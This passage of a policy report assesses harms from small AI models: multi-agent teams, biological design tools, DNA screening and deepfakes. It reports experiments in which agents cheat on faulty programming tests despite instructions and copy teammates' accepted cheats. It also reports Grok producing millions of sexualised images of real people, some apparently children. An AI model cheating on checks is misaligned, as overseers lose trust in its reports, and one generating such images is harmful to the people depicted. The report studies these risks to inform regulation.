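In *Diversity over Scale*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) had five models with 8 to 12 billion parameters write programs for 22 machine-learning competitions. In each of 200 rounds, every model tried to improve the best program so far, and the software kept the best result. The final programs made 16.7% fewer errors than those of Llama 3.3 70B, but did 7.1% worse than those of a newer 122-billion-parameter model.

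Llama was a weak baseline, since it did no better than the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The team also wrote five times as many programs as each single model, and its lead over its best member was too small to rule out chance. The team won medals in 4 of the 22 competitions, while the best agents built on frontier models win medals in up to 80%.

*From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result for a smaller model, one with 124 billion parameters that was trained to divide web research among copies of itself. Before this training, it scored 59% alone and 58% as a team on a hard search test. Afterwards it scored 66.5% alone and 73.5% as a team. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 75.3% as a team. The smaller model was three to seven points behind on three other tests and slightly ahead on a Chinese one.

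But DeepSeek's model also gained almost eight points from working as a team. Teamwork gives people with modest hardware more capable systems, but doesn't necessarily bring them closer to the frontier. It also doesn't always take much computing power. The smaller team used about 337,000 tokens per question, with only 5.1 billion parameters active for each token. That comes to roughly 3.4 × 10^15 FLOP, or less than a minute on one A100 at 30% of its peak speed.

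### When dividing the work helps

Some of the apparent benefit of teams of agents comes from using more inference. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gave single agents and teams the same number of thinking tokens. On questions that require linking several facts, the single agent matched or beat the teams at all but the smallest budget. The paper's explanation is that an agent working from another agent's summary can't have more information about the answer than one with the full material. This assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of everything it reads, which real models don't, especially when there is a lot of it.

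Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, try to predict when a team of agents will outperform a single agent. A single agent makes more mistakes as its record of past work grows, while a team loses information each time one agent hands over to another. They measured both effects for one model on a bookkeeping task and predicted that a team would start to do better at around ten steps. They then tested the task at 20, 50 and 100 steps, and the team did better each time. This supports their account, though they tested only one task and no job shorter than the predicted turning point.

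Whether a team of agents outperforms a single agent also depends heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared 260 combinations of model, task and team structure with equal compute. The best team structure raised performance by 80.8% on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. On a planning game in which each step depends on earlier ones, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. Teams also tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks, although the statistical model behind that figure explains only 37% of the variation in results. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise found that extra agents helped on some subjects, hurt on others, and made results less consistent.

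Searching a large body of code for vulnerabilities is probably easy to split among agents, because they can read different files. Breaking into a network is harder to split, because each step depends on the access gained in the previous one.

### Do errors multiply?

If a job has n steps that each succeed with probability p, and one mistake ruins the job, the chance of finishing it is p^n. A 20-step job succeeds about 36% of the time when each step is 95% reliable, and about 1% of the time when each step is 80% reliable. A long chain of weak models should therefore nearly always fail, unless something catches the errors.

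Teams of AI agents vary in how well they handle problems. Kim and colleagues found that errors multiplied 17.2-fold when agents worked separately and nobody checked the results, but 4.4-fold when a central agent checked them. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tested 18 models on 240 tasks and found that the models' scores fell by 20 to 47 points once a teammate caused a problem.

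Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, correct mistakes by voting on every step. Their system asks the model for the same step again and again until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has one wrong competitor, it wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)^k)

The table applies this formula to a job of 20 steps, with k just large enough for a 95% chance of finishing.

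| Success rate per step | Chance of finishing without voting | Lead needed (k) | Average answers per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 2 | 2 |
| 95% | 36% | 3 | 3.3 |
| 80% | 1% | 5 | 8 |
| 60% | 0.004% | 15 | 75 |

Voting over a few answers can make a fairly reliable model very reliable, but the number of answers needed rises steeply for a weak one. If the model is wrong more than half the time and keeps giving the same wrong answer, voting makes errors more likely.

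Meyerson and colleagues used the method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. With 20 discs, it takes over a million moves, and the small model GPT-4.1 mini made all of them without an error. They calculated that an open model with 20 billion parameters, small enough to run on a gaming graphics card, would have been even cheaper. But every agent had the strategy in its instructions and only had to carry it out. Someone planning a crime with weak models would also have to find the plan, and real jobs rarely come as a list of tiny steps with answers that are easy to compare.

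The calculation also assumes that copies of a model make independent mistakes. Anchan and Sen show how shared errors limit the benefit of repetition. If all copies shared a fifth of the errors in our 95% example, 1% of steps would still fail however many votes the system collected, and all twenty steps would succeed about 82% of the time. Mixing models from different developers may reduce shared errors.

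Even the original 36% isn't very reassuring, because many attackers can try again. Three independent attempts would give a 74% chance of at least one success. The odds are more reassuring for harms where a failed attempt is expensive or alerts the victim.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

A group of agents can also behave badly without anyone intending it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 preregistered experiments on reward hacking, which means passing an automated check by cheating. The experiments used about 20,000 agents from six commercial models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade cheating and told the agent to report any problem it couldn't solve as specified.

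When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' work, which labelled code as accepted if it passed the tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These were live teams, so part of the gap may be due to problems that made cheating more likely regardless of what agents saw. Vaid's experiments with planted cheats are better evidence of cause and effect. One planted cheat raised the rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model behind about 80% of the agents, and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1.

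Catching cheats offered limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheats also cheated. An agent that sees a cheat learns a working method and gets a hint that cheating is allowed. Rejecting the cheat removes the hint, but the agent still knows the method.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for other agents. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds on one problem, but none of 3,055 agents cheated on another, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

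Whether agents copy a cheat also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Warnings from honest agents kept cheating in the networks at 12% instead of 30%. They worked much less well once the record had labelled a cheat as accepted, and 82% of agents then cheated despite a warning.

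Vaid studied only cheating on programming tests, which is a fairly minor offence. But Vaid did not retrain the models between the solitary and group experiments, so testing each agent alone would have missed most of the cheating. Vaid recommends that evaluators let agents see other agents' graded work. A law with a compute threshold could require such tests from the largest developers. But the effect also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, which are far too small for today's thresholds to cover.

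## Can small biological models enable catastrophic harm?

A small model can be dangerous if it is very good at one dangerous thing. Researchers worry about this most in biology. Biological design tools are models trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological material. In *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, a paper from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), Smith, Rose and colleagues describe these tools as narrow but highly capable.

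A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the chain. Other tools do the reverse, taking a shape, or a target that the protein should stick to, and proposing proteins that might fit. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, learned from DNA much as a chatbot's model learns from text, and it can write new stretches of DNA. Scientists use these tools to develop drugs, vaccines and enzymes. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) warns that the same tools could help someone develop a new pathogen or get around existing countermeasures.

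### Why they need so little compute

Protein models have one kind of problem to solve, while chatbots have to learn grammar, history, programming and much else. Protein models also have less data to learn from, because much of the most useful data comes from slow laboratory work. According to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, the quality and availability of data seem to limit progress more than compute does. Where the models' training compute is known, it ranges from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP. One A100 running at 30% of its peak speed can perform 10^17 FLOP in less than 20 minutes.

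More compute doesn't reliably make a biological model better. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* describes the gains from scale as modest or inconsistent. An earlier survey, Epoch AI's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, found that training compute for biological models rose substantially from 2017 to 2021 and more slowly afterwards. Training compute thresholds rely on a link between compute and capability that is weak in biology.

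The table compares three well-known models with past and present thresholds. ESM3 is a protein model from EvolutionaryScale. The figure for Evo 2 comes from the 6 × parameters × tokens rule, with 40 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion tokens.

| Model or threshold | Training compute in FLOP |
|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Under 10^23 |
| Former US threshold for biological models | 10^23 |
| ESM3, largest version | 1.1 × 10^24 |
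| Evo 2 | 2.2 × 10^24 |
| European threshold | 10^25 |
| Californian threshold | 10^26 |

Even a much larger biological model might fall outside current laws. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose only if it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. California's law applies to models trained on broad data and designed for general use. A model that only generates DNA sequences probably meets neither description, however much compute its developer uses.

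### The threshold of 10^23

President Biden's 2023 executive order avoided this gap. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) notes that the order set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies had to report their training plans, security measures and safety tests to the government for any such model trained with more than 10^23 operations, compared with 10^26 for other models. This requirement ended with the order in January 2025.

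A similar rule today would cover Evo 2 and the largest ESM3, so a feasible compute rule could reach part of this risk. But it would miss AlphaFold 2 and the version of ESM3 that anyone can download, which has only 1.4 billion parameters. Training that version would have reached 10^23 FLOP only if it had used about 12 trillion tokens, about fifteen times the number in the whole ESM3 dataset.

Lowering the threshold further would mostly burden universities, which produce the large majority of publicly documented biological models. It would also miss many models made by fine-tuning earlier ones. About one in five models in Epoch AI's database was made this way.

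### How dangerous are the existing tools?

Epoch AI's database contains 1,196 models released since September 2024. Only 3.2% have any documented safeguards, and more than half of those are frontier language models such as GPT-5.2. Excluding frontier language models, 1.4% have documented safeguards. Of all the models, 2.5% have a documented risk assessment from before release. Developers published the weights of about 23% and limited 3.8% to API access.

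These figures show how little attention most developers pay to misuse, but they don't show that 98.6% of biological tools are dangerous and unprotected. Many of the tools perform tasks such as predicting whether a small molecule will make a good drug, and may not need safeguards. Epoch AI also used language models to read most of the papers. Its staff checked every reported safeguard by hand, which corrected false reports but not cases where the language models missed a safeguard.

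The Global Risk Index, by RAND and CLTR, directly assessed 57 state-of-the-art biological tools for their potential for misuse. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 received a "Red" rating, for high concern, and another 15 an "Amber" rating, which calls for case-by-case review. Several of the Red tools can predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen escape immunity. Vaccine developers want the same predictions, so banning such tools would do some harm to public health. The index covers only leading tools, so its share of Red ratings can't be applied to Epoch AI's much broader list. A one-off list soon goes out of date in this field, and RAND now plans to rate new tools continuously.

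In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported the first working virus genomes designed by AI. The viruses infect only bacteria. Of about 300 designs, 16 produced working viruses, and the researchers could find those only by making and testing the designs. The work extended AI design from single proteins to a complete, very small genome. It doesn't show that a model could do the same for a virus that infects people, and the developers of the genome model Evo 2 had left such viruses out of its training data.

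### GPT-6 as a protein designer

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general language models can design proteins using reasoning and ordinary code. Before this, one could treat biological tools and general language models as separate problems.

In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and helped choose which designs to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets, with at least one success for every target. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares this with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised tool. In a second experiment, GPT-6 models rewrote the binding parts of existing antibodies and similar proteins. The new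 versions bound in 70% of cases in one test and 66% in another, though this is an easier task than designing a protein from scratch.

In a computer test of designs built around a given structural feature, OpenAI's newest internal model succeeded 43.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than RFdiffusion. General models may therefore soon overtake some specialised tools.

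That would bring part of the risk back under rules for large models. GPT-6 is very likely above both the European and the Californian thresholds, so OpenAI has to assess it for serious risks. OpenAI also controls who can use its closed models. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists "trust-based access" among the safeguards for OpenAI's life-science model. If the best protein designer is a closed model like this, a government has much more control over it than over a model file on a university website.

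But the older tools remain available when better ones arrive, and large models make them easier to use. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that an earlier OpenAI model could reproduce published biological AI tools and carry out protein-design workflows, with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off for the test. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is particularly concerned about such combinations of agents and tools in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026). RAND has tested how well seven frontier agents choose and operate biological tools, and identified technical barriers that still hinder them.

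A specialised tool mainly adds to what a trained biologist can do, while a general model can also guide someone without the training. Compute rules are probably most useful against this second kind of help, because the first models to provide it well will come from the largest developers, though open-weight models tend to follow within months.

### From a design to a weapon

A design is only a string of letters. To cause harm, someone has to obtain the materials, make the biological agent, find out whether it works, and produce and spread it without being caught or infected. Each step takes equipment and practical skill that a design tool doesn't provide.

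Testing is an especially serious obstacle. A success rate of 5% or 11% is excellent for a drug company that can openly try hundreds of designs, but much less useful to a small group working in secret. Binding to a target is also far simpler than spreading from person to person, an ability nobody can measure on a computer with much confidence.

The tools are also weaker on such questions than their successes suggest. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, found that large biological models still struggle with cases unlike their training data, including the effects of mutations in viruses. Experts described that period as one of refinement rather than fundamental change. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* reviewed the research up to 2024, found much of it speculative or weak in method, and concluded that the tools of that time posed no immediate risk.

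This is a good argument against expecting a catastrophe from a small model alone. It applies less to a well-equipped laboratory with skilled staff, for which design may be the hard part. The practical barriers may also fall. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow with harmless organisms GPT-6.2 can do by itself. A simulation doesn't test manual skill, but developers wouldn't run such tests if they thought the model couldn't plan and troubleshoot.

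Experts in an NTI exercise considered its fictional scenario of an AI-assisted pandemic plausible in the near term. They thought AI was lowering the barriers for attackers and increasing the harm an attack could do. Such an exercise can't measure how likely an attack is, but a pandemic could kill millions of people, so even a small increase in its likelihood justifies protecting the steps that turn a design into a weapon.

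### Screening DNA orders

Most laboratories order their DNA from companies, which make it from a sequence the laboratory sends. The company can compare the order with a list of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. These checks work the same way whether the design came from a large model, a small one or a textbook.

AI can weaken screening, because the software looks for similarity to known threats and a design tool may produce a protein that works like one but has a different sequence. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers published an entirely computer-based test of four screening programs. The programs missed many AI-altered versions of proteins of concern, and one missed more than three-quarters. After software updates, the programs caught on average about 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to work.

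The team didn't make the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the remaining 3% would have worked. Developers will also have to keep updating the software as design tools improve. But unlike someone stripping the safeguards from an open-weight model, a customer can't keep trying in private, because every suspicious DNA order may draw attention.

Screening began as a voluntary practice. In April 2024 the US government told researchers with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from suppliers that screen (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). A May 2025 order called for a revision. The White House published the new policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and it takes full effect in October 2027.

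NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the main changes. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test screening software and suppliers, which previously vouched for themselves. Suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the letters of DNA), verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for eight years. Benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, must refuse any job that verified software hasn't authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

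The policy still applies only to people who take federal money. A private company or an individual can buy from a supplier that doesn't screen, and suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports further criticisms from American scientists. Kevin Esvelt of MIT considers the minimum length a weakness. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the rules leave out synthesizers already in use, and that people can alter existing DNA without ordering a whole new sequence. NIST also has no guarantee of enough money for the work.

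Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening, and NTI wants lawmakers to combine them into one law covering every supplier that sells in or from the United States. Supporters of an open letter republished by HEAL Security also want mandatory screening. They range from the heads of major AI companies to AI sceptics, which is unusually broad backing for an AI policy proposal. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and says foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to American customers.

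*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026), written for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, sets a goal for 2030 that more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers, and that 90% recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. That would leave up to a fifth of suppliers without full screening, so the plan depends on attackers not knowing which ones they are. A law that covered every supplier would be safer.

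### Controlling hazardous data

If data limits biological models more than compute does, controlling data may be a better way to limit dangerous abilities than controlling compute. Two leading developers have tried this. The Arc Institute left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of Evo 2's training data, and EvolutionaryScale removed some viral data when training the open version of ESM3. Both models performed noticeably worse on tasks involving the excluded viruses.

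Data filtering offers fairly weak protection once a model's weights are public. Scale AI and several research partners tested open biological models and found that harmful knowledge may persist despite filtering, and that common techniques can recover it. Epoch AI warns that users can restore a missing ability by fine-tuning a model on the excluded data. These findings are more worrying than the results for filtered language models, which resisted a fair amount of fine-tuning. One possible reason is that living things share ancestors, so a model can learn something about an excluded virus from its relatives. Researchers don't yet know how much a model can learn this way. If it can learn the dangerous part from distant organisms, restricting data on a few pathogens will achieve little.

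Filtering also can't stop another developer from downloading the same data, so some biosecurity researchers want to control access to the data. They would keep open access as the default and restrict only a narrow class of new data that could give models dangerous abilities. Data already online can't be recalled, much like published weights. But new measurements of what makes a pathogen more dangerous could still be restricted, because they come from a limited number of laboratories and funders can attach conditions to the work.

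Approved scientists could still use the restricted data. NTI has proposed managed access for the tools, with several risk levels and checks on who is requesting access, and the same approach could work for data. Some scientists already accept similar conditions. GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences, requires users to register and agree to its terms, yet 38 of the models in Epoch AI's survey were trained on it.

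## What harm do cheap image, video and voice generators do?

A deepfake is a synthetic image, video or recording of a real person that looks or sounds authentic. Anyone with a good gaming PC can make one, and deepfakes have already harmed a great many people. Most of the harm involves sexual images of adults, sexual images of children, fraud, or political deception.

### From DeepNude to add-on files

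Puri notes that DeepNude, the 2019 app that produced fake nudes, used a variant of a small model called pix2pix. Pix2pix learns to turn one kind of picture into another, such as a sketch into a photo, from paired examples. Its inventors trained one version on 400 images in under two hours on a single graphics card. DeepNude's developer withdrew the app within days of the first press reports, but copies still circulate.

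Stable Diffusion, an open model from 2022, can generate images of almost anything from a text description. It starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the description. Training the first version took 150,000 chip-hours on A100s, or about 5 × 10^22 FLOP if the chips ran at 30% of their peak speed. That is 1/200 of the European threshold and below even a threshold of 10^23 FLOP.

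A general model doesn't know what a private person looks like, so users adapt it. The usual method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). An image model consists largely of big tables of weights. LoRA leaves each table W unchanged and trains two narrow tables, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The adapted model then uses

W + B × A

A table with 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns holds about 9.4 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold about 98,000 weights, roughly 1% as many. The result is a small add-on file that anyone with the base model can load.

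Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found in *Deepfakes on Demand* that making such a file can take as few as 20 pictures, a graphics card with 24 GB of memory and about 15 minutes. An A100 running at 30% of its peak speed performs about 8 × 10^16 FLOP in that time, less than a hundred-millionth of the European threshold.

A user can usually clone a voice without training a model. The developer has already trained one on recordings of many speakers, so that it learned how the same words sound in different voices. The user supplies a text and a short recording of the voice, and the model generates a recording of the text in that voice. Microsoft's VALL-E, from 2023, needed only a three-second recording. Researchers trained a later open model, F5-TTS, on eight A100s in a little over a week, using roughly 5 × 10^20 FLOP.

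People are poor at spotting AI-generated faces and voices. Puri cites one experiment in which participants recognised fake faces about 60% of the time, barely better than guessing, and another that found a similar rate for synthetic speech. Both experiments used generators much smaller than today's.

### Sexual images of adults

Hawkins and colleagues counted add-on files and other adapted models on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. By the end of 2024, users had uploaded 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" and downloaded them almost 15 million times. In a separate sample of 2,083 deepfake models from Civitai and Hugging Face, 96% depicted women. Some of the people depicted were little known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

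This is a count of tools, and each file can produce any number of images, or none, and not every image will be sexual. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy" and well under 1% "nude", but Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people, so uploaders had a reason to hide what a model was for. The count also leaves out models that people trained for themselves or shared in private groups. It is good evidence that the tools are popular and easy to get, but it doesn't show how many women have been harmed.

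Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, a better open image model that users could adapt easily. By December, 44% of new Flux add-ons on Civitai depicted real people. A rule on releasing base models might therefore have reduced the problem, but it would have had to cover image models trained with far less compute than today's thresholds.

### Sexual images of children

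The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material. According to its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, IWF analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos that were criminal under British law in 2025. The number of videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025, an increase the charity partly attributes to new open video models. About 65% of the AI videos it assessed over the two years fell into the most severe legal category.

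The IWF's two-year total implies about 7,000 still images in 2024 and 4,600 in 2025, a fall of roughly a third. Its analysts think some offenders switched to video. The count then rose to 6,310 in the first half of 2026, according to bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). That is the widely reported 40% increase over the whole of 2025, but 2025 was a low year. The numbers also depend on where analysts look and what the public reports to them.

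UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) estimates that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes within a year. The estimate comes from a survey by UNICEF and its partners of about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in each country. In some countries the rate was 1 in 25, or about 40 children in the sample, so the margin of error is at least 1.2 percentage points either way. Children can only report images they know about, and some may mistake ordinary editing for AI. Even so, the survey suggests a far larger problem than the IWF's count of a few thousand images does.

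British children can report sexual images of themselves through a service called Report Remove. In the first half of 2026, 420 reports involved images that the child believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Both figures include images altered without AI.

Many AI-generated images of child sexual abuse use the faces or bodies of real children, including earlier victims of abuse. Even the images that don't show real children make it harder for the police to work out which children need rescuing.

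### Fraud

The FBI began counting AI-related complaints in 2025 and received 22,364 that year, with losses of $893 million, according to its *2025 IC3 Report* (2026). The table compares AI-related losses with total reported losses for each type of fraud.

| Type of fraud | AI-related losses | All reported losses | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632 million | $8.6 billion | 7.3% |
| Fake business emails and payment requests | $30 million | $3.0 billion | 1.0% |
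| Romance and false trust | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Employment | $13 million | $363 million | 3.5% |
| Impersonating officials | $7 million | $798 million | 0.9% |

Victims reported losing just over $5 million to "distress" scams, in which the caller uses a cloned voice to imitate a relative who urgently needs money. That is less than 1% of the AI-related total, but criminals also use cloned voices in business and investment fraud, and the FBI doesn't separate those losses. In the best-known case, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup paid out about $25 million in 2024 after a video call with deepfakes of colleagues.

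The true figures are probably much higher, because a case is counted only if the victim notices the AI, mentions it and files a complaint. The FBI says many investment victims don't realise how far AI was involved. But the total may also include some schemes that merely advertised an AI product. The Consumer Federation of America puts AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). That is about seven times the FBI's figure, and the federation's estimate for all online crime is also about seven times what victims reported. The federation seems to have applied the same correction for unreported crime to both, so we can learn little from the $6.3 billion about how often victims fail to notice AI.

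Limits on computing power would hardly affect these harms. Puri's simulated voice-cloning and phishing campaigns needed only a few old chips, and a fraudster can also use a commercial voice service.

### Political deception in the 2026 midterms

By one count, campaigns and their allies spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the November 2026 US midterms, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024. Nieman Lab reported the figure in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026) and noted that about 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups.

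Most of that money may have gone to ads that weren't deceptive. According to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026), some ads used AI in place of stock footage, while others were deepfakes, such as an invented monologue by a candidate for the Senate in Texas. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which studies political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, more than 70% of which did not disclose it.

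Neither figure measures how many voters believed something false or changed their vote. A deepfake from an official campaign is also easier to counter than an anonymous one, because opponents and journalists know who paid for it.

### Grok undresses people on request

The largest known case of image abuse involved a big company's hosted service, xAI's chatbot Grok. It answers users publicly on the social network X, which belongs to the same group as xAI. In late December 2025, users began asking Grok to undress people in photos or put them in bikinis, and it posted the results. The targets included children. Elon Musk, who controls both companies, initially joined in by reposting pictures of himself and Bill Gates in bikinis, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*.

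The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January and, with the help of an AI classifier, judged 65% of them sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That share implies about 3 million sexualised images in total, of which an estimated 23,000 appeared to show children. The New York Times gave a lower figure of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

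In these estimates, the group counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. It also did not look at the prompts, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out, so the total includes pictures of people who don't exist. The figure for children rests on only about 100 images in the sample, which makes it uncertain by about a fifth even if the classifier made no mistakes. Some of those images may not meet the legal definition of child abuse material. Even so, Grok produced sexual images of real people on a huge scale.

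On 9 January xAI limited Grok's editing of existing images to paying users. Five days later X restricted Grok's ability to undress real people in images. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had become the first countries to block Grok. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such images were still on the platform.

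This happened because xAI chose to put an image editor with weak safeguards inside a social network, and it did not depend on the model being small. xAI hosted the model, so it could change the service for everyone within two weeks, but nobody can do the same for the add-on files people have downloaded from Civitai.

Grok's language models are very likely above the training compute thresholds, but the rules tied to those thresholds did not cover this case. California's law had just come into force on 1 January 2026, but it concerns catastrophic risks, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The European code of practice for the largest models concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. Lawmakers could require developers to test models above the compute threshold for sexual deepfakes,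 but it would make more sense to apply that duty to every service that edits photos, since a company can build a nudification app on a tiny model.

The EU's Digital Services Act already required very large platforms, including X, to assess and reduce the risks they create. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, argues that this should have helped prevent the scandal, and asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or better enforcement of those it has. The European Commission opened an investigation of X over Grok in January. Ofcom (2026), Britain's media regulator, was still giving updates on its own Grok investigation in October. Even if investigations this slow can lead to punishment for a company, they do little for the people in the pictures.

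### Criminal law and bans on nudification tools

Britain has made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to adapt or distribute AI models designed to generate child abuse material. It has also made it a crime to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, even if the creator never shares it. According to Hawkins and colleagues, critics had objected that the earlier Online Safety Act covered only the sharing of such images.

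AI-generated child abuse material is still legal in some EU member states, according to the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which wants a pending directive to make it illegal in all of them. An EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect in the first week of December 2026. The British government has also moved to ban them.

Criminal law works best against people who sell a tool openly or send a fake to someone who can identify them, such as a classmate. It is much weaker against an anonymous user abroad, and the police cannot see what somebody generates at home. A ban on special-purpose tools also leaves general image models available, which users can adapt for the same purpose. The IWF therefore wants companies to be required to make general models safe before release. The British government plans to let approved bodies test models for this kind of abuse, but companies have no legal duty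 to take part.

### The 48-hour rule

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-made ones. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the platform requirements.

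There is good evidence that a legal duty changes what platforms do. For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues posted 50 AI-generated nudes of invented people on X. They reported half as copyright violations, which American law gives platforms a strong reason to remove, and half under X's own policy on intimate images. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within about a day, but had removed none of the others after three weeks.

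Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation object that the 48-hour rule will lead to wrongful removals. A platform faces penalties for leaving an illegal image up but is protected if it removes a lawful one in good faith, and the law sets no procedure for the person who posted the image to appeal. Someone could use the rule to suppress journalism, satire or consensual adult material. Experience with copyright suggests the worry is justified. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield estimated in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016) that nearly 30% of automated copyright requests were questionable. An appeal procedure and penalties for knowingly false requests would address much of this problem without slowing removals for real victims.

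The 48 hours are also a long time on a social network. Grok would have made about 550,000 more sexualised images in that time at the rate the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated. Victims also have to discover an image first. UNICEF wants companies to stop this material before it circulates. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned British platforms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of intimate images and deepfakes.

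One such measure is to store a digital fingerprint of each reported image and block later uploads that match it. This spares victims from reporting the same image repeatedly, but it can't block a new fake, which has no stored fingerprint.

### App stores, model hosts and payment firms

Most people who want a deepfake look for an easy app or a finished file, and a few companies control access to those. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could digitally undress people in images, although both companies had rules against such apps. Apple and Google removed some of them after the report.

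Model hosts can act early because they see a file before anyone downloads it. Civitai prohibited models for making photorealistic images of children and looked for them, and Hawkins and colleagues found none on the site. Civitai also reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models made for child abuse material. Its rules on adults were looser, and it hosted many celebrity models. A few users had uploaded a large share of these, including one who posted 975, so banning a few accounts might remove a lot of them. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that hosts should ask for proof of consent before accepting a model of a real person.

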